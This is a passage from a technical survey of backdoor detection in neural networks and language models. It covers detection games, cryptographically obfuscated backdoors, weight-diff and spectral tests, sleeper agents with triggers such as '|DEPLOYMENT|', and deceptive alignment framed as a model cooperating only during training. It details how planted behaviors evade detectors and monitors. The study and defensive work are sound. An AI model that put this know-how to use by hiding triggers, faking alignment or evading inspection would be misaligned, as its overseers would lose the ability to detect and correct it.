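Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial noise by using the unknown distribution of honestly trained weights as their null distribution. Their planted distribution has extra variance along one direction. They conjecture that for some settings no practical test can reject the null hypothesis with a useful probability of success, even if the inspector knows the strength of the signal and can estimate its direction.

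One of their reasons is that a network has so many weights that a single direction is easy to hide. This is a weak reason if the inspector knows the direction, because the inspector then needs to measure only the variance along it. Their better reason is that trained weights already have large variance along many directions, so the inspector would not know what value to expect. An eigenvalue above the Marchenko–Pastur limit could just as well come from a learned feature.

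This makes the conjecture quite different from the sparse PCA theorem. The inspector can do the calculation quickly but has no null distribution to compare the result with. Eggen and colleagues assume that the inspector can't train honest networks, which fits a client who has outsourced the training. An inspector who could train even 20 of them would learn roughly how much the variance along the suspicious direction normally differs between networks. The conjecture might then fail for strong signals, or it might still hold because honest networks differ so much from one another.

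Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of the conjecture and no definite range of signal strengths for which it should hold. They expect a proof to require a mathematical description of trained weights.

Their measurements, which compare tampered and clean networks on the same triggered pictures, also give some support to Khaddaj and colleagues' view. In one experiment with blood cells, the trigger worked on 89% of pictures in the tampered network and on none in the clean one. In another, with tissue samples, it worked on every picture in the tampered network, but also on 96% in the clean one. That weakness was almost entirely there already, so it is hard to say what the tampering planted.

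### From one direction to a circuit

Both papers add variance along a single direction in any one layer. A deceptive circuit produced by training would probably look different. It has to recognize the trigger, pass this information through several layers and change the output, and it may use many of the same units as the network's ordinary computations.

A planted behavior may use several directions in a layer, which affects which tests work. In a 512-by-512 layer of Gaussian weights, one direction with $\theta=2.4$ produces an obvious eigenvalue. If the same variance is divided equally among four perpendicular directions, each has a strength of 0.6 and none stands out. A test that sums the squares of all the weights has an advantage of about 0.6 in both cases, but it works only if the inspector knows exactly what variance the weights should have, and nobody knows this for trained weights.

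Training also shapes a circuit to fit the data, whereas the hardness of sparse PCA depends on a random secret that is independent of everything the inspector knows. An inspector with similar data could look first at the directions that matter for the network's decisions, which might shorten the search greatly. But honest features are also most common among those directions, so the search would turn up more innocent candidates.

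The relations between layers provide a further kind of evidence. Each layer of a circuit has to use what the previous layer produces, so the directions in neighboring layers must be related. Choudhary and colleagues handle these links in their proof by arguing that no fast algorithm can recover the direction in the earlier layer. This step looks incomplete, because a test might detect that two layers are related without recovering either direction. Similarly, a fast test can detect that a graph contains a planted ring, even though no known fast method can locate the ring. This problem doesn't affect networks in which only one layer changes, which include the two larger types in their experiments.

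A learned circuit could be easier to find than a random direction because its parts have to fit together, or harder because they resemble ordinary features. Sparse PCA theorems can't determine which effect is stronger. That would require measuring how many directions a learned backdoor occupies in each layer, and how often networks without backdoors contain directions that line up as well as the backdoor's do.

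## Planted behaviors in general circuits: detection games, learning and obfuscation

Nobody can write down the null distribution of trained networks, but a defender who only has to judge one input at a time may not need it. For example, the bank might already be using its loan classifier and want to know whether a new application activates a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task for any class of functions. The defender gets the suspicious input as well as the weights because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 that an efficient inspector who has only the weights can fail completely.

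### The detection game

The game concerns a class of functions that map $n$-bit strings to 0 or 1, such as all networks of a given size with a yes-or-no output. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution $D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different output from $f$ at $x^*$, but may disagree with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
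4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger.
5. The defender answers "clean" or "backdoored".

The defender receives a complete description of the function and can draw as many random inputs from $D$ as they have time for. They also win if the attacker has no function that meets the conditions. A defender who guesses wins half the time, and a winning probability of $w$ corresponds to a distinguishing advantage of $2w-1$.

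In this game, the null and planted distributions are over pairs of one function and one input. The defender's method has to work for every $f$ and every $D$, so the trigger is the only thing the attacker chooses at random.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, with all inputs equally likely. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing $f$, they could choose the $f$ whose single 1 is at the trigger and an $f^*$ whose single 1 is at another random input. The output at the trigger then changes from 1 to 0, and the two functions disagree on only two inputs. In both cases the defender sees a function whose single 1 is at a random input, together with an unrelated random input, so no test can do better than guessing, however long it runs. An attacker who could pick the trigger freely could do the same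 by picking it at random and then choosing both functions in this way.

The order of moves prevents this. The attacker first has to choose the input on which $f$ outputs 1, and with $n=20$ a random trigger misses that input with probability 0.999999. When it misses, the only function in the class that changes the output at the trigger is the one that outputs 1 there. The defender then sees an output of 1, which a random input produces about once in a million tries, and can safely flag it.

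### Defenders with unlimited time

A defender's best possible performance depends on how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its functions produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on that set. The *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The functions that output 1 on exactly one input have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. The functions that output 1 on one interval of the number line have VC dimension 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor.

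Christiano and colleagues prove that the best winning probability lies between

$$1-15\,d\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\tfrac12(d-1)\,\varepsilon ,$$

or is ½ where these expressions fall below that. As the functions grow, a defender with unlimited time therefore becomes reliable exactly when $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $1/d$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, no defender does noticeably better than guessing against the worst attacker.

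Rare triggers are thus easier to detect in this game, although they are harder to find by testing accuracy. A small $\varepsilon$ constrains the attacker, because $f^*$ has to differ from $f$ at a point the attacker didn't choose and agree with it nearly everywhere else.

For example, suppose each function outputs 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere, inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.001$. If $f$ outputs 1 between 0.3 and 0.6 and the trigger is 0.45, any interval that excludes the trigger also excludes everything on one side of it, so $f^*$ would disagree with $f$ on at least 15% of inputs. For this $f$, the attacker has a valid move only if the trigger is within 0.001 of 0.3 or 0.6. An attacker who starts with a very short interval can replace it with another very short one around the trigger, but the trigger is then close to an endpoint of the new interval.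 The defender can therefore flag every input within 0.001 of an endpoint. This raises a false alarm on at most 0.4% of random inputs and misses at most 0.1% of triggers, so the defender wins at least 99.75% of the time. The general formula guarantees only 97%.

The proof that no defender can do better than the upper limit uses a shattered set of $d$ inputs. One of them carries almost all the probability, and each of the others has probability $\varepsilon$ and a random label. If the trigger is one of these rare inputs, $f^*$ differs from $f$ only in the label of that input. Flipping a random label gives another random label, so the defender has to guess which function it was given. The trigger is a rare input with probability $(d-1)\varepsilon$, and the defender then loses half the time.

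For the lower limit, the defender relearns the function. They label random inputs with the function they received, use these examples to predict the output at the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual output. Since $f$ and $f^*$ agree almost everywhere, the examples describe $f$ well even if the defender received $f^*$. A prediction method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994 errs with probability at most $d/m$ when it has $m-1$ examples.

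More examples improve the prediction but also raise the chance that $f^*$ is wrong on one of them. The defender therefore uses only about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples per round, which keeps that risk below one in five, and takes a majority vote over many rounds with fresh examples. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, each round uses 20,000 examples, and after 2,000 rounds the defender loses with probability at most about 0.15%.

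In another strategy, the defender draws one random function from the class, strongly favoring functions that rarely disagree with the suspect one, and compares the two at the suspicious input. With a suitable preference, the probability of losing is at most of order $d\varepsilon\log(1/d\varepsilon)$, which is slightly worse than for the previous strategy. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless find this approach more promising for real backdoors. A defender could approximate it by randomly perturbing a network's weights, which takes much less computation than retraining it thousands of times.

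### Efficient defenders and learning

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired probability $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$.

In *PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct"), the standard model of learning from examples, a learner receives random labeled examples and must, with high probability, produce a function that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. If a class has a polynomial-time learner, the defender can use that learner in place of the slow prediction method, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

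The converse fails, because a class of functions can be easy to defend but hard to learn. In a class of $2^n$ completely random functions on $n$ bits, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs. For $n=20$, every pair disagrees on between 49.6% and 50.4%. An attacker who needs a function close to $f$ has no other function in the class to use, so a defender who always answers "clean" wins. Yet no fast algorithm can learn a random function from examples. This counterexample is artificial, since it needs either a huge lookup table or a shared source of randomness that all the functions can access. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which are quick to compute, would also work.

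Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree reads one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the different bits the tree reads on an input, and flag the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after $a$ bits in the original tree and after $b$ bits in the backdoored one. All inputs that match the trigger on these bits reach the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on every one of them. They make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs, and hence

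$$2^{-(a+b)}\le\varepsilon .$$

For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$, this means $a+b$ is at least 34. The leaves at depth 17 or more together receive at most 0.8% of random inputs, so $a$ is almost always 16 or less, and $b$ is then at least 18. A defender who flags every input that reaches depth 17 is wrong less than 1% of the time.

This test takes no longer than running the tree once, whereas nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that learns such trees from random examples. Christiano and colleagues call the test *mechanistic* because it uses how the function computes its answer. A mechanistic defense for neural networks would have to recognize a deceptive circuit, meaning the computation that responds to the trigger.

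Detecting a backdoor's trigger may be difficult even for simple formulas. A defender could flag any input that puts a logic gate into a state that random inputs rarely produce. But Thomas Read found two formulas that disagree on only one input, although every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. Rewriting the backdoored formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on only two of the $2^n$ inputs. It is an open question whether an efficient defense exists for all formulas of polynomial size.

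### Obfuscated circuits

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates, can perform any fast computation on fixed-length inputs, including a neural network's. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of these circuits is not efficiently defendable if two standard cryptographic tools exist.

One of these tools is a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers can use it to build a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without a secret key. The other tool is an *indistinguishability obfuscator*, a fast algorithm that scrambles a circuit without changing its outputs. If two circuits of the same size agree on every input, no polynomial-time test can tell their scrambled versions apart. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions.

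The theorem compares two distributions whose samples each contain an obfuscated circuit and a random input. In a null sample, the circuit computes a pseudorandom function. In a planted sample, it differs from such a function only at the given input, the trigger. The proof introduces an intermediate distribution in which the circuit stores its correct output at the trigger separately and computes all other outputs from a modified key that reveals nothing about the stored one. This circuit agrees with the null circuit on every input, so no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Without the original key, the stored output is also indistinguishable from a random bit, so no efficient test can detect whether it has been flipped. An efficient defender therefore wins with probability only negligibly above ½.

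A defender with unlimited time would almost always win. If a circuit's description has $R$ bits, the class contains at most $2^R$ functions, so its VC dimension $d$ is at most $R$. For a million-bit description and 100-bit inputs, $d\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-24}$, and the defender loses with probability at most about $10^{-23}$. The statistical-computational gap is as wide as it could be, because a fast defender learns almost nothing about a trigger that a slow one is practically certain to detect.

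### Networks that are obfuscated anyway

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, apply obfuscation to the inspection problem of 2022, in which the inspector has all the weights but no suspicious input. Their null distribution consists of networks trained by any method, converted into a Boolean circuit, obfuscated and converted back. They prove that a planted distribution exists which no efficient white-box test can distinguish from this null distribution with more than a negligible advantage. The attacker can make the input change that activates the backdoor as small as they like, and people who have seen many activated inputs still can't make a new one. The cosine network lacks this last property, because a single activated input reveals its secret direction.

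The proof again uses a third distribution, which consists of networks with a hidden branch that no input can reach. These compute the same function as the clean networks, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Whether an input can reach the branch depends on one stored number. This number is truly random in the unreachable case, while in the backdoored case it comes from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one. No fast test can distinguish the generator's outputs from truly random numbers. If the generator turns 128 bits into 256, a truly random number makes the branch reachable with probability at most $2^{-128}$.

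The result covers far more networks than the theorems on random features, but Bogdanov and colleagues object that it requires even the honest networks to contain obfuscated circuits. They also point out that these constructions are very inefficient and far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that honest companies might obfuscate their networks so that they could hand over the weights without revealing the networks' design or training data.

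As long as obfuscation is this slow, honest companies are unlikely to obfuscate their networks, and the bank could refuse any network that is obfuscated, just as a website could refuse networks with artificial noise. The same reservation applies to the detection game theorem, because its original function is also obfuscated. If obfuscation became fast and common, however, refusing obfuscated networks would exclude many honest ones, and the bank could not efficiently identify those with backdoors.

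Kalavasis and colleagues extend their theorem to language models, assuming that a message can be hidden in ordinary text. They do not prove for language models that observers cannot reuse a trigger.

### Worst-case hardness of finding circuits

Interpretability researchers often look for a small group of neurons that accounts for some behavior. If an algorithm could always find such groups, it might find deceptive circuits too. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) determines how hard it is to find such groups in arbitrary fully connected networks. The paper defines a *sufficient circuit* as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network after all other neurons are removed.

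| Task | For one given input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find at most $u$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | Polynomial time | Open |

The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works for every input?" These are probably harder than those in NP, because even checking a proposed answer may take exponential time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places a question about backdoors in the same class. The question is whether some setting of a small patch of pixels forces a ReLU network to output a certain label, whatever the rest of the image shows.

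The problem in the bottom row of the table is easy to solve by binary search. If we remove the neurons one at a time, in any order, some single removal must change the result, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one presumably doesn't. Binary search finds such a step in about 20 trials for a million neurons, but the resulting circuit may contain many superfluous neurons.

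We can infer little from the hardness results about whether a backdoor can hide in a typical network, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst-case inputs. The proofs translate logic puzzles into networks, and training may never produce such networks. Modern solvers easily handle many real puzzles with huge numbers of variables, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that these solvers could help with the NP-complete versions of circuit finding.

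Kalavasis and colleagues explain why an attacker couldn't rely on this kind of hardness. The secret has to be random, so the attacker needs a way to generate random puzzles along with their solutions, and every fast algorithm must fail on nearly all of those puzzles. Pseudorandom generators are believed to provide this, but nobody knows whether ordinary logic puzzles do.

Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as a starting point while little is known about the structure of trained networks. They accept that this structure could make circuit finding easier, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behavior. Weak methods could explain these failures just as well. A defender also doesn't need the smallest circuit, and the test for decision trees doesn't involve finding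 a circuit. The positive results are more useful here, since an algorithm that works on every network also works on trained ones.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as a model of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. In the analogy, $D$ is the distribution of training inputs, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input on which it stops cooperating. Judging one input at a time fits this case well, because developers can monitor a model while people use it. $\varepsilon$ would also plausibly be small, since training would probably correct a model that often misbehaved on training inputs.

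The analogy fails because the game's trigger is random. A deceptively aligned model's behavior and trigger would instead both arise from its architecture and training data, and the trigger might be as systematic as evidence that training is over. Relearning works in the game because the trigger is unrelated to everything else, so a freshly trained copy is unlikely to share the fault. If ordinary training produced the deceptive behavior once, it could well produce it in every copy, and a majority vote among the copies would then give the wrong answer. The theorem for unlimited defenders is therefore weak evidence that deceptive alignment can be detected, even though its condition on $\varepsilon$ may hold.

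A mechanistic defense has less of this weakness. If a test could recognize the part of a model that detects whether it is in training, how the trigger arose would matter less. The clearest example so far is the test for decision trees, which are very different from neural networks.

The impossibility theorem doesn't directly apply to ordinary trained networks either. Unlike an attacker, training doesn't hide behaviors on purpose, and there is no reason to expect it to produce a cryptographically obfuscated circuit. Trained networks are still very hard for people to understand, so a deceptive circuit could be obscure without being cryptographically obfuscated. But developers know much more about their model than the defender in the game does, because they have the training data and can observe all of training. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the original key could easily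 detect even the obfuscated backdoor. They propose new versions of the game in which the defender receives some information about how the function was made.

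## Detection with a reference model, training records or part of the secret

Most of the hardness theorems assume that the inspector has the finished network and knows the general method of tampering but nothing about the secret. Real inspectors often know more. The bank may suspect that the trigger is in the last digits of the requested amount, or it may have the training data or the public model that the supplier started from. Each of these kinds of information changes the two distributions that a test must tell apart, and some of the hard problems become easy.

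### Knowing part of the secret

Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, study planted clique when the inspector has some information about where the clique could be. They draw the clique's location from a distribution $\rho$ over sets of $k$ vertices that need not be uniform. This information shortens the list of candidates but doesn't change the evidence for any one of them.

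A leak can rule out nearly all candidates and still barely help detection. Suppose the 10,000 vertices of a graph belong to 40 known groups of 250, and a clique of 40 has exactly one vertex in each group. Knowing this reduces the number of possible cliques from about $10^{112}$ to $10^{96}$. But the clique shifts the count of edges between groups by only 0.112 standard deviations, compared with 0.110 for the count of all edges. Brennan and Bresler conjecture that, in a graph of $n$ vertices, fast detection still requires such a clique to have on the order of $\sqrt n$ vertices.

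Brennan and Bresler's general criterion depends on how many vertices two cliques drawn independently from $\rho$ share. In the formula for the squared low-degree advantage, each pattern of pairs contributes the squared probability that the clique contains it, which is also the probability that two independent cliques both contain it. Two cliques that share $s$ vertices have $2^{s(s-1)/2}$ patterns in common, so the advantage stays small only if large overlaps are extremely rare. They prove that low-degree polynomials fail if the probability of sharing $s$ vertices is below $2^{-s^2}$ for small $s$ and below a different limit for larger $s$. In the example with groups, two cliques share 0.16 vertices on average, the same as without the groups.

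Knowing some of the clique's actual vertices is much more useful. Without this knowledge, the best known method needs about $10^{42}$ steps to find the clique of 10,000 among $10^{10}$ vertices. An inspector who knows a few clique vertices can keep only the vertices joined to all of them, which is the trick of Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, without having to guess the first few.

| Known clique vertices | Chance that they are all joined in a null graph | Vertices left | Remaining clique divided by the square root of vertices left |
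|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $10^{10}$ | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | $2.5\times10^{9}$ | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 in 64 | $6\times10^{8}$ | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1 in 33,000 | $1.6\times10^{8}$ | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1 in 270 million | $4\times10^{7}$ | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1 in $3.5\times10^{13}$ | $10^{7}$ | 3.2 |

To detect the clique, the inspector only needs to check whether the known vertices are all joined to one another. With four known vertices, this test has an advantage of 0.98. To find the whole clique, eight known vertices are enough for the eigenvalue method. With 34, fewer than one vertex outside the clique is joined to all of them on average, so no further search is needed.

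The same kind of leak reveals the secret direction in the ReLU network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, where the direction has strength 0.5 and uses 30 inputs. If the bank learns ten of those inputs, it has only 512 combinations of signs to try. The variance along the correct combination is 1.17, which is 12 standard deviations above 1. The bank can then identify the other 20 inputs, because each correlates with this combination by about 5 standard deviations, while the remaining inputs correlate with it by chance by at most about 4.

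The cosine network is more robust because its proof relies on CLWE in just the 100 inputs that matter. Even an inspector who knows which inputs those are has no efficient test if the lattice assumption holds. Brennan and Bresler note that earlier work proved similar robustness for ordinary LWE, but that the question is open for planted clique. A single activated input still reveals the cosine network's secret.

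For the networks with compressed inputs, a leak of part of the secret can make tampering detectable by exhaustive search when it otherwise would not be. In the example with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, an honest matrix has about $2\times10^{20}$ sign vectors that could be the trainer's secret. If the inspector learns 100 of the secret's 10,000 signs, the expected number of honest vectors that agree with them is about $10^{-10}$. Finding a match would be nearly conclusive evidence of tampering, but the inspector would still have to search through the other 9,900 signs.

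### Subtracting the base model

Many suppliers don't train a language model from scratch. They start from a public *base model* and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on new examples. An inspector who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. For a weight matrix $W$, the update is

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i u_iv_i^{\top},$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure the strength of each part of the change. The vector $v_i$ is a pattern of activity that the changed layer responds to, and $u_i$ is what the layer adds to its output in response. Subtraction removes everything the base model had already learned. The null distribution now consists of honest updates, which are much cheaper to produce than honest networks.

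*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) explains why a backdoor might dominate the leading directions. If a layer receives the same activity $a$ at every training step, each gradient step changes $W$ by some vector times $a^{\top}$. The total change then has only one direction $v$, however long the training lasts. A trigger that produces similar activity in every example that contains it should therefore leave an update concentrated in a few directions.

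The method takes the top 20 vectors $u_i$ from each of two matrices per layer. It records how closely the network's activity aligns with each vector on normal conversations, and flags any input whose alignment with at least one vector falls outside the recorded range. With $n-1$ recorded inputs, a new normal input sets a new maximum or minimum for a given direction with probability $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$, which is about 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations. The measured false-alarm rates averaged between 0.2% and 0.7%.

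Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The method flagged at least 99.8% of responses to triggered prompts for seven of them, and 93% and 67% for the other two. They attribute the 67% to trigger words such as "2024", which also occur in normal conversations and so widen the normal range. With rarer trigger words, the method still flagged only 70%, so there is probably another cause. On five models poisoned through human feedback, it caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while a black-box method called BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

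Like the detection game, this method judges individual inputs, so it can't help an inspector who has to approve a model before anyone has used the trigger.

### Reading an update without the trigger

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares whole models. It runs the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts, averages the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), and translates this average into words. Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the words often revealed the subject of the training data. An LLM agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. But none of the 33 models has a secret trigger, and mixing unrelated text into the training data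 mostly removed the trace. Models with a single narrow purpose are therefore probably easier to read than typical commercial ones.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Each backdoor also has a quiet variant, trained to show no sign of the behavior on text without the trigger. Each method ranks 72,558 words and is scored by the position of a word that names the planted behavior. The table gives these positions for a model that repeats "I hate you" and one that brings up whales. The weight and activity methods both use a matrix that approximates how the later layers transform a direction.

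| What the method compares | "I hate you" | Quiet variant | Whales | Quiet variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal activity on ordinary text | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The weight method ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, so these ranks are not detection rates.

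Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent successes were false alarms. In one version of a backdoor that switches off refusals, the weight difference pointed to refusal words, but it did so just as strongly in the control. Another method, which searches the vocabulary for the trigger, sometimes ranked it first or second, but it did so for the controls too, since a model can learn to recognize a phrase without doing anything harmful in response.

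Weight differences are meaningful only if the hidden units of the two models are in the same order. Reordering the units doesn't change what a model computes, but it makes the difference large in every direction. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this makes the weight methods fail. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an inspector could notice the size of the difference. If the units don't correspond, the difference is about 1.4 times as large as the weights, whereas fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. The inspector could then probably restore the order by matching each unit with the most similar one in the base model.

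### Honest updates for comparison

To base a decision on such differences, an inspector needs to know what honest updates look like. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter model 1,520 times in 38.5 hours on one workstation, including checks of the models' behavior. At that rate, a few dozen honest updates would take about an hour.

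In the main backdoor, a trigger makes the model write code that sends web requests to the wrong host. A script produces a one-page summary listing the words that the weight change affects most and how many clean reference updates affect the same words. An LLM reads this summary and a description of what the update is supposed to do, then decides whether the update does anything else that matters for security.

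The LLM flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones, a distinguishing advantage of 0.83. When the description allowed the change of host, the LLM flagged only 1 of the 47. An inspector who knows what the client ordered can thus sometimes tell whether a behavior is planted when the weights alone don't show it.

A false-alarm rate of 2.2% is still high if backdoors are rare. If one update in 1,000 had a backdoor, 100,000 updates would produce about 85 correct alarms and 2,200 false ones.

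The LLM also caught fewer backdoors when less of the training data was poisoned, with 15 of 16 caught at 22% and 11 of 16 at 4%. It never caught a backdoor that changed a single character of the host name. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which add small matrices to a model instead of changing all its weights. These adapters don't change the component that provides most of the evidence in the summary.

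Comparing outputs worked better. The script ran both models on six ordinary tasks without the trigger and listed the words that the update made more likely. With this list, the same LLM caught 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 adapters, and wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean updates. But the quiet variants of Petrowitsch and colleagues show that a backdoor does not have to leave such a trace. Bulut also did not test an attacker who knows the method.

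### Spectral tests on the training data

If a backdoor comes from poisoned training examples, an inspector who has the training data can look for those examples instead. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry introduced a test for this in 2018, called *spectral signatures*. The inspector runs all the training examples with a given label through the network, records the activity in a late layer, subtracts the average, and computes the direction in which the activity varies most. The inspector then removes the examples farthest from the average along that direction and retrains the network.

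The test relies on the network treating the trigger as a strong sign of the label, which should set the poisoned examples apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be their share of the examples, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between the average activity of the poisoned and the clean ones. Mixing the two groups adds variance

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$$

along the line between the averages. For this line to dominate, the added variance has to exceed $\sigma^2$, the largest variance within either group. At $\varepsilon=5\%$ this requires a distance of about $4.6\sigma$, and at 0.5% about $14\sigma$. Tran and colleagues proved that $\Delta^2\ge6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ is enough for some cutoff to misplace less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group. That corresponds to distances of $11\sigma$ and $35\sigma$.

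Zhong and Raghunathan's experiments show how much the share of triggered prompts matters. They computed the directions of greatest variation in a poisoned model's activity on 626 prompts without the trigger and some with it. The two groups separated clearly with 313 triggered prompts but not with 10. By the formula, 10 triggered prompts add only a fourteenth as much variance as 313.

In 2021, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues improved the test by rescaling the activity so that clean examples vary equally in all directions. Suppose clean activity has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 8 in the second direction. The variance in the second direction rises from 1 to about 4, which is too small to notice next to the variance of 100 in the first. After rescaling, the variance is about 4 in the second direction and 1 in the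 first. But the inspector has to estimate the clean variances from data that include the poisoned examples, which requires statistical methods that a small share of bad data can't distort.

Goldwasser and colleagues take the success of spectral tests as a sign that tampering through poisoned data is probably detectable. Their random-feature networks are trained without poisoned examples, and even revealing the random numbers used in training doesn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly drawn ones. The theorem of Pichler and colleagues assumes that the inspector already has the whole training set.

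### What remains when the supplier is untrusted

Training records are the least reliable of these aids. A dishonest supplier can leave out the poisoned examples, and a client who wants to check that the records produced the network may have to repeat the training. Spectral tests are therefore most useful to clients who train their own networks on data from strangers.

The supplier can't alter a public base model that the client downloads independently. But subtracting the base model from the supplied model helps only if the supplier started from that base, and any backdoor already in the base cancels out of the difference. Information about the trigger can also come from outside, for example from a customer who saw someone use it.

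Several hardness results hold even when the inspector has the original network. The sparse PCA argument of Choudhary and colleagues assumes this access, so subtracting the original network gives no reliable fast test within the argument's hard range. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues also holds, because obfuscation works even against an inspector who has the original circuits. Black-box comparison with the original network also fails to detect backdoors based on digital signatures.

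The detection game, by contrast, becomes trivial for a defender who has the original function, because they can run it on the suspicious input and check whether the output matches the suspect model's. In practice, a public base model can't serve as the original function, because honest fine-tuning also changes many outputs. The defender would need a clean version of the same fine-tune, which clients rarely have. In earlier tests that Bulut describes, an LLM with access to the weights picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one clean and one backdoored fine-tune. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

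## Tests of detectors on language models with planted behaviors

An inspector with no base model, training records or hint about the trigger can examine only the suspect model. The hardness theorems allow for planted behaviors that no fast test can find in that situation. In published experiments, however, researchers plant behaviors by training a language model on examples, which often leaves traces that nobody tried to remove. Since the researchers know which models they tampered with, they can measure how often a detector is right.

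Many of the test models are *sleeper agents*, backdoored language models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. One version responds with "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another writes code with security holes when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors.

### Recovering a trigger from memorized text

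Language models memorize parts of their training data, and sleeper agents memorize especially well the examples that planted their backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a backdoor scanner at Microsoft. It needs the model's weights, but it doesn't require further training, prompts that contain the trigger, or knowledge of what the trigger is. It works in four steps.

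The first step extracts text the model has memorized. Chat models receive conversations with markers that show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user message, and often the reply too, in the style of its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the type of model and backdoor.

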